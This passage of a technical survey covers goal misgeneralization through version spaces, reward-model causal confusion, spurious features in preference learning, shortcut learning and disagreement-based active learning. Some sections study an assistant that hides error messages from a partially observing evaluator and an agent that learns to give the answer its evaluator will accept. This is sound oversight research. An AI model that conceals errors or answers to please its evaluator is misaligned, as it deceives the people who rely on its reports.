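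All of this depends on having the right model of the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the assumed model, for instance in the discount factor, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. An equation derived from a wrong model is more dangerous than a half-space, because it can exclude the intended goal while appearing to identify it.

### Reward models that learned from correlated features

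Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested how well a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons predicts the quality of a policy trained on it. For each of three simulated robots, they used a known reward function as the ground truth to label 52,326 pairs of runs. They then trained a neural network to predict reward from the labels, and used reinforcement learning to train a policy on the learned reward.

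| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward function gave a higher score to the policy trained on it than to the much better policy trained on the true reward, so poor training of the policies does not explain these failures.

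The feeding robot's training data had two correlated features because nearly all the recorded runs brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. In front of the mouth, the distance to it equals the signed difference in position, so a penalty on either ranks the runs alike. Ten centimetres behind the mouth, the distance is 10 and the signed difference is −10. The network had learned to penalize the signed difference, so the policy moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. Optimization makes such errors worse, because maximizing the learned reward favours states where the two features differ in a way that raises that reward.

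Here the problem was mostly that the head was fitted to too few runs. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) argue that weight on the wrong feature can persist even with unlimited data from the same distribution. They study *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which tunes a language model directly on pairs of answers that people have ranked. They call a feature *spurious* if it correlates with people's choices in training but doesn't affect how good an answer is.

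Take one feature for quality, $q$, and one spurious feature, length $\ell$. Scale both so that the squared difference between two answers averages 1, and let $\rho$ be the average product of the two differences. Let $m_q$ and $m_\ell$ be the average amounts by which the preferred answer exceeds the rejected one. For small differences in score, their general solution reduces to

$$w_\ell\propto\frac{m_\ell-\rho\,m_q}{1-\rho^2},\qquad w_q\propto\frac{m_q-\rho\,m_\ell}{1-\rho^2}$$

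The length weight has two sources, a direct one if preferred answers are longer on average ($m_\ell\ne0$) and an indirect one through quality if length and quality correlate ($\rho\ne0$). Their theorem states that the weight is "generically" nonzero if either is present. There is an important exception. If people judge by quality alone, and differences in length rise on average in proportion to differences in quality, then $m_\ell=\rho\,m_q$ and the two sources cancel exactly. With $\rho=0.8$ and $m_q=0.3$, this happens at $m_\ell=0.24$. If people also like length a little for its own sake, so that $m_\ell$ is 0.3, the formula gives length exactly as much weight as quality, and more data from the same people will not correct this. Correlation alone therefore need not give length any weight, but a high correlation greatly magnifies small biases in the labels.

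Moya and colleagues propose adding *ties*, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in a spurious feature, with a winner chosen at random. In a linear model, each tie adds a row to the feature matrix. If two CoinRun episodes both miss the coin but only one reaches the end, their features differ by (0, 1). Labelling them equally good gives $w_e=0$, which together with $w_c+w_e=1$ determines the goal. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that ties reduce the spurious weights. In their tests on large language models, ties did so without lowering accuracy on the original kind of data.

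Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show in *Selective Tie Learning* that a tie has no effect if the model already scores its two answers equally. They therefore choose the ties with the largest score gap or the largest predicted effect, which gives about the same benefit as random selection with fewer ties. Making the ties still requires knowing which feature to vary and varying it without changing the answer's quality.

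The more common remedy is to penalize a feature once someone spots it, but this can move the problem elsewhere. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against a learned reward with a length penalty. Its answers became shorter but more confident. Its accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions and did not change on a multiple-choice test. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible.

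Lamparth and colleagues measure a reward model's reliance on each feature by least squares over a fixed set of answers. They assume that no feature is an exact linear combination of the others, so the null space contains only zero. But the weights still depend on the set of answers. Subtracting the length term brings the reliance on length to zero on that set, but training then moves the model towards other answers, where length, confidence and accuracy are related differently. They prove that no score computed on the fixed set can distinguish a removed bias from a relocated one, even for someone who knows the true reward. Telling them apart requires measuring several features at once on answers the trained model produces, and none of the 30 published works they examined on reducing such biases reported this evidence.

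### Evaluators who see only part of what happens

Ties depend on somebody's judgement that two answers are equally good. In a discussion of the post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, one participant imagines a labeller who can't observe whether an answer is good, only whether it looks good after careful inspection. Another participant concedes that ties from this labeller can't teach a model to go beyond how answers look after careful inspection, though they can still reduce its reliance on cruder impressions.

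Lang and colleagues calculate what such a labeller's feedback leaves open. Their evaluator sees an observation $o$, such as a log file, and assigns a probability to each run that could have produced it. Collect these probabilities in a matrix $B$, with a row for each observation and a column for each run, and let $g$ be the list of the runs' true returns. The evaluator compares observations by their expected returns, the entries of $Bg$. Even with unlimited comparisons and full knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs, a learner can find $g$ only up to an added constant and a vector $g'$ that meets two conditions:

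$$Bg'=0\quad\text{and}\quad g'\text{ is the list of returns of some reward function}$$

The vectors that meet both conditions form a linear subspace, which they call the *ambiguity*. The null space of $B$ now replaces the null space of $\Phi$.

One of their examples is an assistant that installs graphics software and can suppress error messages. After a successful installation, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed them. Suppose the evaluator considers both cases equally likely, and the feedback implies that such a log is worth 5 on average. The returns without and with suppression could then be 5 and 5, 9 and 1, or −95 and 105. The last pair makes hiding errors the best policy, whereas potential-based shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

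The second condition sometimes removes the ambiguity completely. A run's return is the sum of the rewards for its states, and runs share states, so one can't change each run's return at will. In another of their examples, where the assistant can produce long logs that the evaluator would rather not read, no nonzero $g'$ meets both conditions, so the feedback determines the returns.

Lang and colleagues tested four settings of these examples with a simulated evaluator. The standard method, which treats the evaluator's impressions as true, never learned the best policy. A learner with a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs learned it in three of the four settings. In the fourth, ambiguity remained and the learner kept hiding errors. Ambiguity also remained in one of the three successful settings, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck.

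In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), the evaluator forms a belief about how strongly each feature is present, rather than assigning probabilities to whole runs, which people don't really do. The evaluator then scores the believed feature vector with the same weights as the true one. If these beliefs are known, the feedback determines the returns of all possible runs whenever the true feature vector of every run lies in the span of the believed feature vectors. This is the same test as for a new state's reward, except that the rows of the matrix are now the believed feature vectors.

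Suppose a CoinRun evaluator cares only about the coin but looks only at the last screen, and assumes that any character at the end has taken the coin. One run takes the coin and reaches the end, another only reaches the end, and the evaluator gives both a score of 1. A learner that fits the scores to the true (coin, end) features, (1, 1) and (0, 1), gets $w_c=0$ and $w_e=1$, so its version space contains only the wrong goal. A learner that fits the scores to the features the evaluator believes each run had, (1, 1) both times, gets the line $w_c+w_e=1$, which includes the intended goal. If the evaluator then watches an agent take a coin in the middle of a level and gives it 1, the believed features are (1, 0), and the second learner's weights must be $w_c=1$ and $w_e=0$. This learner then assigns a reward of 0 to reaching the end without the coin, although the evaluator has never knowingly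 scored such a run.

The method needs a model of the evaluator's beliefs, and Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has a list of the features that people use. They prove that a rougher model is enough if it can represent every combination of returns and feedback that the true one allows and its own ambiguity is zero. They tentatively propose building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models.

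## How the learner's representation decides which ambiguities exist

Every version space so far came from a hypothesis class fixed in advance, whether 49 conjunctions or all the weightings of a few known features. With a different class, the same training can leave a different set of goals.

### A learner with no bias

Excluding no goals would keep the right one, but a learner without bias does no better than random guessing on instances it has not seen. Bias here means anything besides the examples that influences what the learner infers from them. Mitchell argued for this conclusion in a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, and Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) restate it in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*.

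The 18 outcomes of the coin example show why. If any subset of them may be the rewarded concept, there are $2^{18}$, or 262,144, concepts. Each label removes half of those that remain, so three labels leave $2^{15}$, or 32,768. For every remaining concept that includes an untried outcome, such as a yellow key at the start, there is another that differs only in leaving it out, and both fit the data. The remaining concepts therefore split 16,384 to 16,384 on each of the 15 untried outcomes. Even after 17 labels, two concepts would remain, and they would differ only on the eighteenth outcome.

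The same three labels left 3 of the 49 conjunctions, and those 3 agree on 7 of the 15 untried outcomes. For instance, none of them rewards a yellow key at the start. The agent has never seen a key, so that prediction comes from the restriction to conjunctions as much as from the data.

Mitchell defines the *inductive bias* of a learner $L$ as the smallest set of assumptions $B$ that turns its guesses into deductions:

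$$(\forall x)\ \ (B\wedge D\wedge x)\vdash L(x,D)$$

Here $L(x,D)$ is the learner's answer for instance $x$ after examples $D$, and $\vdash$ means "logically entails". A learner that only looks up stored examples needs no assumptions but has no answer for any of the 15 untried outcomes. Candidate elimination assumes that the class contains the target concept, and it has an answer for 7 of them. Find-S also assumes that an outcome earns no reward unless the data and the class together imply that it does. It answers "no reward" for all 15, which is wrong for four of them if the intended goal is "coin".

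The restriction to conjunctions is a *language bias*, also known as a restriction bias, because it limits what the learner can express. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* contrasts it with a *preference bias*, which ranks hypotheses without forbidding any. For example, a program that learns decision trees can represent every true-or-false function of its inputs but favours those with small trees. A preference bias affects which member of the version space the learner returns, but doesn't shrink the space.

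### Adding and removing features

Enlarging the class of goals can only add members to the version space. Designers usually change the class by adding or removing a feature, which changes many goals at once.

Suppose we add a fourth attribute, whether the object touches a wall, and both coins at the end touched one while the gem in the middle did not. The class grows from 49 conjunctions to 145, and 7 now fit the three outcomes instead of 3, including "anything that touches a wall". If $k$ attributes are present in both rewarded outcomes and absent from the unrewarded one, any nonempty combination of them fits, so $2^k-1$ conjunctions remain, or 1,023 when $k=10$.

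Even an attribute that never varied in training enlarges the set. If every level had a blue background, each of the three original goals that fit the training data also has a version that requires a blue background, for a total of six. Coin colour added no goals because one rewarded coin was yellow and the other red.

Removing an attribute can eliminate an ambiguity. If the designer removes place, the three outcomes become a rewarded yellow coin, an unrewarded red gem and a rewarded red coin, and only "coin" fits all three. The ambiguity between the coin and the end is gone, although the agent has done nothing new. If the designer removes the object instead, only "end" fits.

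| What the learner can express | Concepts at the start | Left after three outcomes | Untried outcomes settled (of 15) | Settled wrongly if the goal is "coin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any set of outcomes | 262,144 | 32,768 | 0 | 0 |
| conjunctions of object, place and colour | 49 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| conjunctions of object and colour | 13 | 1 ("coin") | 15 | 0 |
| conjunctions of place and colour | 13 | 1 ("end") | 15 | 8 |

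In the last row, the two boundaries have converged to a single hypothesis, which normally means the learner has found the target. The learner's records don't distinguish this row from the one above it. The error appears only if the agent takes, say, a yellow key at the end and receives nothing. This learner describes the key and the first rewarded coin identically, so no hypothesis fits both outcomes and the version space becomes empty.

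Utgoff and Mitchell treat an empty version space as a signal to look for new terms, provided the labels are correct. In their example, a program is learning when a certain method of integrating powers of cosine works. The method works for the fifth and seventh powers but not for an even power, and the program's language has a term for "integer" but none for "odd integer". One repair is to add the term "5 or 7", which fits the data but would not help with the ninth power. Another is to trace the solved problem backwards to find what the method needed from the exponent, which gives "odd integer". Utgoff and Mitchell warn that many suggested terms will be wrong, and propose asking the trainer about a well-chosen new example to decide between them.

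That remedy requires an empty set, so it doesn't help while the coin is always at the end. With a linear model fitted by least squares, even an empty set can go unnoticed, since the fit returns the best available weights when none are consistent with the data. With the coin feature alone, the CoinRun data give $w_c=1$. With the end feature alone, they give $w_e=1$, which fits perfectly but is the wrong goal. With both features, they leave a line of consistent weights. In general, a new feature adds a dimension to the set of consistent weights if its training values are a weighted sum of the other features' values, and otherwise leaves the dimension unchanged.

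Removing features can therefore prevent misgeneralization, but only if the designer already knows which feature is the proxy and can keep the learner from recovering it. If the class has no attribute for place but still has the one for touching a wall, three conjunctions survive again: "coin", "touching a wall" and "coin touching a wall". An agent that learns from screen images has many such substitutes for a removed feature.

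### Reward tables and shared features

The least restrictive way to represent a goal is a table with a separate reward for each state. With 18 outcomes, three observed rewards fix three entries and leave the other 15 free to take any value. If each of these is independently as likely to be above 1 as below it, the chance that no untried outcome has a higher reward than the coins is 1 in 32,768. A goal drawn at random from this set would almost always favour something the agent never tried.

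Suppose instead that an outcome's reward is the sum of one number for its object, one for its place and one for its colour. The possible reward functions then have 6 dimensions instead of 18, and the three outcomes leave 3 of them undetermined. The two coins earned the same reward, so colour makes no difference, and a yellow gem in the middle must be worth 0, like the red one. That conclusion would not follow from a table, which gives each outcome its own separate number.

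As in the linear models above, this holds only if the numbers add. If the designer values yellow gems but doesn't care about the colour of coins, the intended goal lies outside the additive class, although any table-based learner would have kept it. Sharing shrinks the set of goals by letting evidence about one state count as evidence about another, and it fails when the two states differ in a way the features leave out.

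### The true answer and the evaluator's answer

Two goals can be ambiguous only if the learner can represent both. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* examines a case where this is hard to avoid. An agent receives measurements from a weather station and a question about some variable $Y$, such as whether the sun shone. It gives an answer $D$. An evaluator that cannot see the sun forms its own best guess $E$, and the agent earns 1 if $D=E$ and 0 otherwise. The model of the environment contains both $Y$ and $E$, so there is a goal for each. With $o$ for what the agent observes, they are

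$$U=1\ \text{ if }\ D=\arg\max_y \Pr(Y=y\mid o)\qquad\qquad \tilde U=1\ \text{ if }\ D=E$$

and 0 otherwise. An agent with the goal $U$ gives the answer most likely to be true, and an agent with $\tilde U$ gives the one the evaluator will accept.

As with the engineer who labelled code, the two goals have the same best answers wherever the evaluator is right, so better feedback in training cannot distinguish them. Training may therefore produce an agent with the goal $\tilde U$. This is the paper's Theorem 5.2, which follows from its lemma on ambiguous goals.

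Theorem 5.1, the companion result for evaluators who err during training, turns on which mistakes the agent can learn to predict. A mistake is *learnable* if, on some training distribution, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth, given what the agent observes:

$$\arg\max_y\Pr(E=y\mid o)\ \ne\ \arg\max_y\Pr(Y=y\mid o)$$

An evaluator who errs at random one time in ten makes no learnable mistakes, because the truth is still the answer most likely to match the verdict. But if the evaluator mistakes every windy day for an overcast one, an agent that can see the wind measurement gets more reward by answering "overcast" on sunny, windy days. The goal of answering truthfully is then no longer in the version space, just as "coin" was eliminated after one wrong label, so every agent that is optimal in training gives the evaluator's answer. The theorem covers almost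 all single-decision environments in which the best policy depends on the probabilities of the world's states and the agent's answer affects only its reward.

Both theorems assume that the agent's model of the environment has the same variables as the true one, and that questions name these variables unambiguously in a language the agent and the developers share. An agent asked about sunshine, for example, has a variable for sunshine. The paper borrows the term *ontology mismatch* for cases where this assumption fails. Relaxing it would require separate models for the agent and the developers, and a specification of how their variables correspond. The paper suggests an existing formalism for games with incomplete information as a possible basis. This formalism would also allow the evaluator to have a faulty model of the world, whereas the theorems assume a correct one. A harder, conceptual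 problem is that it is unclear what an honest answer would be to a question about a variable with no counterpart in the agent's model.

A mismatch could create a worse problem than the one in the theorems. If the agent has no variable for sunshine, its class of goals doesn't include the truthful one, but it probably still includes "give the answer the evaluator will accept", because the evaluator's verdict determines every reward. As in the coin example without the object attribute, the ambiguity would disappear and leave the wrong goal.

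### Which features a network uses

Nobody writes down the hypothesis class of a neural network. A large enough network can approximate almost any function, so in principle its class is close to that of the learner with no bias. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) shows that networks behave very differently from that learner on a task called *parity*. The input is a string of 16 bits, which allows 65,536 possible strings, and the label depends on whether the number of ones in a hidden half of the positions is odd or even. After training on 8,000 examples, both a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, and a simpler *multilayer perceptron* labelled new strings without error. An unbiased learner would have been evenly split between the two labels on each of the more than 57,000 strings it had not seen.

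What a network learns also depends on how it is trained. The same transformer, given the same 10,000 training steps but new examples at every step, failed to learn parity on strings longer than 10 bits. Paren attributes this to slower optimization, since the network did not fit even its training data in that time. The network can represent parity on 16 bits and sometimes learns it, but it did not when the examples were new at every step. In this sense, the *effective* class, meaning the functions that training can reach, is not known in advance.

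Within that class, networks favour some features over others. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on objects whose shape and colour predicted the label equally well. They tested how accurately a simple linear classifier could read each feature from the network's internal activity. It read colour almost perfectly and shape much less accurately, sometimes less accurately than before training. When shape and texture were the predictors, it read shape more accurately. Untrained networks showed the same order, with colour easiest to read and texture hardest. This order does not hold for every task, as Brown and Young's maze agents generally depended more on shape than on colour.

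Hermann and Lampinen also trained a network on data in which an easy feature was less reliable than a difficult one. Half of each 32-bit input encoded a feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the other half encoded a feature that required combining bits nonlinearly. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the difficult feature matched it 90% of the time. An ideal learner with enough data would have relied more on the difficult feature, although 256 training examples may have been too few to find it.

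Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate the two influences. *Predictivity* is how reliably a feature indicates the label in training, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They made a feature more available by multiplying its signal, and found that a sufficiently amplified feature could beat a more predictive one. The bias grew with the depth of the network. For a very wide network with one hidden layer of the common ReLU type, and with several approximations, they derive that the network relies more on feature 1 than on feature 2 if

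$$a_1\mu_1>a_2\mu_2$$

where $a$ is the strength of a feature's signal and $\mu$ is a number that rises with its predictivity. It is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. By this formula, the less reliable feature takes over once its signal is about 1.24 times as strong. The same analysis finds no bias of this kind in a linear network.

In the image experiments, making an object larger had a similar effect. A standard image classifier preferred the larger of two coloured shapes even when the smaller one predicted the label better. On photographs of birds, the classifier relied on the background more than the background's predictive value justified, and shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds shown outside their usual habitat. This may partly explain why CoinRun agents miss the coin. The coin is small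 on the screen, whereas moving right requires hardly any visual information.

Availability can vary with predictivity. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured the availability of shortcut features and found that it increased with their correlation with the true label. The measure missed a shortcut that the network learned later than another one, so it can't be relied on to find every proxy in a dataset.

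A network won't necessarily use a feature that predicts perfectly. Paren built data with one feature that was always right and five simpler ones that were each right 60% of the time. With 8,000 examples and simple features of 4 or 6 bits, neither the transformer nor the perceptron learned to use the perfect feature if it was 10 bits or longer. In other tests, the transformer did better with unreliable features and the perceptron with complicated ones. The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the architecture alone may not explain the difference.

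Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when a network should switch from one feature to another. They treat learning as data compression. A model $p$ costs $L(p)$ bits to describe, plus on average $D(p)$ extra bits for each of $N$ labels it predicts imperfectly, and the learner picks the model with the smallest total:

$$L(p)+N\,D(p)$$

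Suppose a shortcut takes 200 bits to describe and wastes 0.12 bits per label, while the intended feature takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.02. The shortcut gives the shorter total description below 8,000 examples, and the intended feature does above that. If a third model takes 5,000 bits and wastes nothing because it exploits an intricate quirk of the training data, it gives the shortest total after 200,000 examples. More data can therefore help at first and then hurt. Marty and colleagues report that networks trained on coloured handwritten digits with small watermarks changed features in the order the theory predicts. In ordinary CoinRun training, "coin" and "end" fit every level equally well, so the difference in $D$ is zero and the theory implies that the network learns the goal with the shorter description however large $N$ becomes.

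Looking inside a trained network does not straightforwardly reveal its class either. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one, both perfectly. The easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the activity of the layer just before the output, and the hard one for about 5%. An analyst who judged importance by variance would largely miss the hard feature. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. The original experiments, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), suggest that such imbalances may reinforce themselves, because later layers favour whatever the earlier ones represent strongly.

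Hermann and Lampinen recommend a check that needs less compute. It measures how easily a linear classifier can read each candidate feature from the untrained network. In their experiments, this predicted which of two equally reliable features the network would favour after training. The check can only rank features that somebody has thought to test, so it misses any proxy that nobody has listed.

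## The region where consistent goals disagree

A version space with many members does no harm in situations where they all give the same answer. The *region of disagreement* contains the situations where they don't. For a set $V$ of hypotheses, *Activized Learning* (2011) defines it as

$$\mathrm{DIS}(V)=\{x:\ h_1(x)\ne h_2(x)\ \text{for some}\ h_1,h_2\in V\}$$

### The region in the coin example

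Three hypotheses are consistent with the three outcomes of the coin example: "coin", "end" and "coin at the end". All three reward the two coins at the end, one yellow and one red. None of them rewards the eight outcomes that have neither a coin nor the end. They disagree on the other eight of the 18 outcomes, which are the four coins at the start or in the middle and the four gems and keys at the end.

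The boundary sets are enough to find the region. An outcome lies outside it if every member of $S$ covers the outcome, since all the hypotheses then reward it, or if no member of $G$ does, since none of them then rewards it. Applying this rule after each outcome gives:

| Outcomes seen | Hypotheses left | Outcomes in dispute (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 49 | 18 |
| yellow coin at the end | 8 | 17 |
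| red gem in the middle | 7 | 13 |
| red coin at the end | 3 | 8 |

The first outcome eliminated 41 hypotheses but settled no situation other than the one observed. The lecture slides *Active Learning* explain that, in general, a learner can shrink its version space a great deal without making the remaining hypotheses agree much more often. How often they disagree depends on how likely the disputed situations are, and therefore on the distribution the situations are drawn from.

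### Probability in training and afterwards

Suppose training produces only coins at the end and outcomes with neither feature, as in CoinRun. The region of disagreement then has probability zero under the training distribution. If all 18 outcomes are equally likely after deployment, it has probability 8/18, or about 44%.

More training data of the same kind cannot reduce the 44%, because no new outcome falls inside the region.

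Ordinary learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that training and test situations come from the same distribution. Situations that are common in testing are then common in training too, and the data soon settle them. Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2015), in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, give a bound on what remains. Let $m$ be the number of training examples, and let $\hat n$ be the size of the smallest subset of them that leaves the same version space. If the class contains the true hypothesis and the labels are right, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

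$$P(\mathrm{DIS}(V))\le\frac{10\,\hat n\ln(em/\hat n)+4\ln(2/\delta)}{m}$$

In the coin example, $\hat n$ stays at 3 however many outcomes follow, because the two coins and the gem already eliminate every goal that the training outcomes rule out. With 95% confidence, the probability of the disagreement region under the training distribution $P$ is at most 2.9% after 10,000 outcomes and 0.04% after a million. These bounds don't limit the region's probability under any other distribution.

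The region doesn't always shrink, even when the distribution stays the same. Suppose each situation is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, each hypothesis is an interval in which the agent receives a penalty, and the true interval is a single point, so in practice the agent never receives one. After any finite amount of data, an interval consisting of just one untried point still fits. The hypotheses that fit therefore disagree about every untried point, and the region keeps probability 1. The bound doesn't help, because every example rules out a hypothesis that no other example does, so $\hat n=m$.

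Yet each surviving interval must fit between two neighbouring data points, so with enough data a learner could pick any of them and make very few mistakes. It still could not rule out a penalty at any particular untried point. *Activized Learning* explains the difference from better-behaved cases by the *disagreement core*, the part of the region that remains however close to the truth the hypotheses are required to be. The core is the threshold itself for a threshold on a line, but the whole line for the single-point interval.

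### Asking only where the answer is in doubt

A learner that can ask for labels should not waste questions on situations outside the region. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm that researchers now call CAL after their initials. It starts with the whole hypothesis class as $V$ and repeats these steps:

1. Take the next situation $x$ from the stream, without its label.
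2. If $x$ is in $\mathrm{DIS}(V)$, ask for the label and remove from $V$ every hypothesis that gets it wrong.
3. If $x$ is not in $\mathrm{DIS}(V)$, go on to the next situation.

CAL ends with the same version space as a learner that asks for every label. The true hypothesis is always in $V$, so when all members of $V$ give $x$ the same label, that label is correct, and asking for it would eliminate no hypotheses. To check whether $x$ is in the region of disagreement, Ying (2017), in *Active Learning Analysis in Realizable Case*, solves Hirsh and colleagues' consistency problem twice, once with $x$ labelled positive and once with $x$ labelled negative. If both problems have a solution, $x$ is in the region.

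If CAL gets its situations from ordinary CoinRun levels, it requests no more labels after the three outcomes, and learning is complete according to its records. If its stream contains all 18 outcomes equally often and the goal is "coin", it needs 1.5 more labels on average. The first disputed outcome is equally likely to be a coin away from the end or another object at the end. The reward for the coin eliminates both rivals, while the label for the other object eliminates only "end", so CAL needs one more label. On average, it takes 4.5 situations to leave only "coin".

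The guarantee depends on correct labels, since one wrong label eliminates the true hypothesis, as it does in candidate elimination. Later versions of the algorithm remove a hypothesis only when strong statistical evidence favors another. *Active Learning* warns that learners of this kind seek out noise because they query points near the boundary between labels, where labels are often least reliable. The same is likely true of rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward on distinguishing levels, but they acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in these corner cases.

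### The disagreement coefficient

How many questions CAL asks depends on how fast the region shrinks as the hypotheses get closer to the truth. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of Convergence in Active Learning*, measures this with the *disagreement coefficient*, which he had introduced a few years earlier. The distance between two hypotheses is the probability that they disagree on a random situation. Let $B(h,r)$ be the set of hypotheses within distance $r$ of $h$. The coefficient is

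$$\theta_h=\sup_{r>0}\frac{P(\mathrm{DIS}(B(h,r)))}{r}$$

Each hypothesis in $B(h,r)$ differs from $h$ on at most a fraction $r$ of situations, but different hypotheses can differ from $h$ on different situations. The coefficient compares the fraction of situations where at least one of them differs from $h$ with $r$, the limit for any single hypothesis.

Suppose a goal rewards every position from some threshold $z$ onwards, with positions spread uniformly between 0 and 1. If $z=0.6$ and $r=0.05$, the ball contains the thresholds from 0.55 to 0.65. These goals disagree on a strip of width 0.1, which is twice $r$. The ratio of width to $r$ is also 2 for every smaller $r$, and it falls below 2 only when the strip is cut off at 0 or 1, so $\theta=2$.

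Intervals are harder. For an interval of width $w$, Hanneke finds that $\theta$ is the larger of $1/w$ and 4, so an interval of width 0.01 has a coefficient of 100. Once $r$ exceeds $w$, a hypothesis can miss the true interval completely and still be within distance $r$. The ball then includes tiny intervals anywhere on the line, so the region of disagreement covers the whole line.

The coefficient enters the number of labels through a short argument, which Ying sets out. After $t$ situations, every remaining hypothesis is, with high probability, within a distance of about $r_t=d\log t/t$ of the truth. Here $d$ is the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of situations that it can label in every possible way (1 for thresholds and 2 for intervals). The remaining hypotheses therefore lie in a ball of radius $r_t$, and the next situation falls in their region of disagreement with probability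 at most $\theta r_t$. Adding this up over $n$ situations gives an expected number of questions of at most a constant times

$$\theta\,d\,(\log n)^2$$

For a threshold, the gap around it is about $2/t$ wide after $t$ situations, so the learner asks about the next situation with probability of about $2/t$. With $z=0.5$, this adds up to about 27 questions in the first million situations.

The disagreement coefficient depends on both the hypothesis and the distribution. Hanneke shows that if each of two distributions gives every set of situations at least $\lambda$ times the probability the other gives it, their coefficients differ by a factor of at most $1/\lambda^2$, which is 4 for $\lambda=1/2$. This bound doesn't apply to the coin example, because training gives probability zero to a set that has probability 44% in deployment, so no positive $\lambda$ satisfies the condition.

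The largest value the coefficient can take over all distributions depends only on the class. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) proves that this value equals the *star number*. This is the size of the largest set of situations for which, starting from some hypothesis in the class, one can switch to another that differs on any chosen situation in the set and agrees on the rest. For thresholds the star number is 2, since only the nearest situation on each side of the threshold can change alone. For intervals it is infinite, and in the worst case choosing which labels to ask for then saves almost no labels.

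Hanneke also proves that the coefficient for a mixture of two distributions is at most the sum of their separate coefficients. The number of questions therefore stays manageable if a designer mixes some deployment situations into training, but the wait for the first useful question may be long. If only one situation in 100,000 falls in the region of disagreement, CAL skips about 100,000 situations before its first question. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) studies learners that must do well on several distributions at once. It defines a coefficient for each distribution and uses the largest.

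### Rewards, actions and reachable states

In concept learning, a hypothesis's answer is a label. A goal gives a reward for each transition and, less directly, a best action in each state, and the two can be in dispute in different places. For linear goals fitted to exact rewards, the states whose reward is in dispute are those with feature vectors outside the span of the training vectors. The states whose best action is in dispute are those where no single action is best under every remaining goal:

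$$\Big\{s:\ \bigcap_{R\in V}\arg\max_a Q^{R}(s,a)=\varnothing\Big\}$$

Suppose a corridor has squares numbered 0 to 10. The agent starts on square 0 and takes the coin on square 7 by stepping on it. One goal gives a reward of 1 for taking the coin, and the other gives 1 for reaching square 10, where the episode ends. The goals therefore give different rewards for entering squares 7 and 10. But if the agent can only move one square at a time, walking right is optimal for both, because the agent must cross square 7 to reach square 10. If the coin were still in place when the agent was on square 8, the optimal moves for the two goals would be opposite, but the agent can't get there without taking the coin.

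Now suppose the agent can also jump two squares. The quickest way to the end is five jumps, which pass over the coin. The quickest way to the coin is three jumps and a step. On square 6, a jump is best under the end goal and a step is best under the coin goal, although both goals give a reward of 0 for entering that square. The goals are unchanged, but they now favor different actions because the agent can reach more states.

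*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a state *$\delta$-significant* at a given step if some policy reaches it at that step with a probability above $\delta$. According to *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026), even a large error about what happens after a very rarely visited state and action has little effect on the value of a policy. Rarely reached states can also be ignored when comparing goals, but only if the rewards are bounded. Suppose the best policy for reaching a state succeeds once in a million tries. A reward of 1 there gives the agent almost no reason to try, but a reward of 10 million makes each try worth 10 on average, which is more than a coin worth 1. The line of weights that fit ordinary CoinRun training contains goals with arbitrarily large rewards.

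A small disagreement about reward can also have a large effect on the best action. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study reward functions that mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to it. In their example, even a slight mixture makes the optimal policy perform badly. The bonus for steps to the right that made pacing between two squares better than taking the coin was large, but a tiny bonus can have the same effect. If the agent has to climb a ladder to a coin worth 1 and gets 0.02 for each step spent on the ladder, staying there forever returns 2 at $\gamma=0.99$, which is more than it gets by taking the coin.

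### Predicting an agent's choices from its behaviour

In the examples so far, the agent understands its environment and only its goal is in doubt. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, instead suppose that an observer knows what the agent is trying to maximize but not what it believes about the world, and ask which choices the observer can rule out in a new environment. Their version space is a set of world models.

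They make three main assumptions:

- The agent acts as if it had a causal model of its environment, which specifies how each variable depends on the others.
- The model is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the results of every decision in the training environment.
- The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its model, and the observer can see this utility $Y$, which lies between 0 and 1.

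The observer also needs data on the results of every decision, including those that the agent seldom takes.

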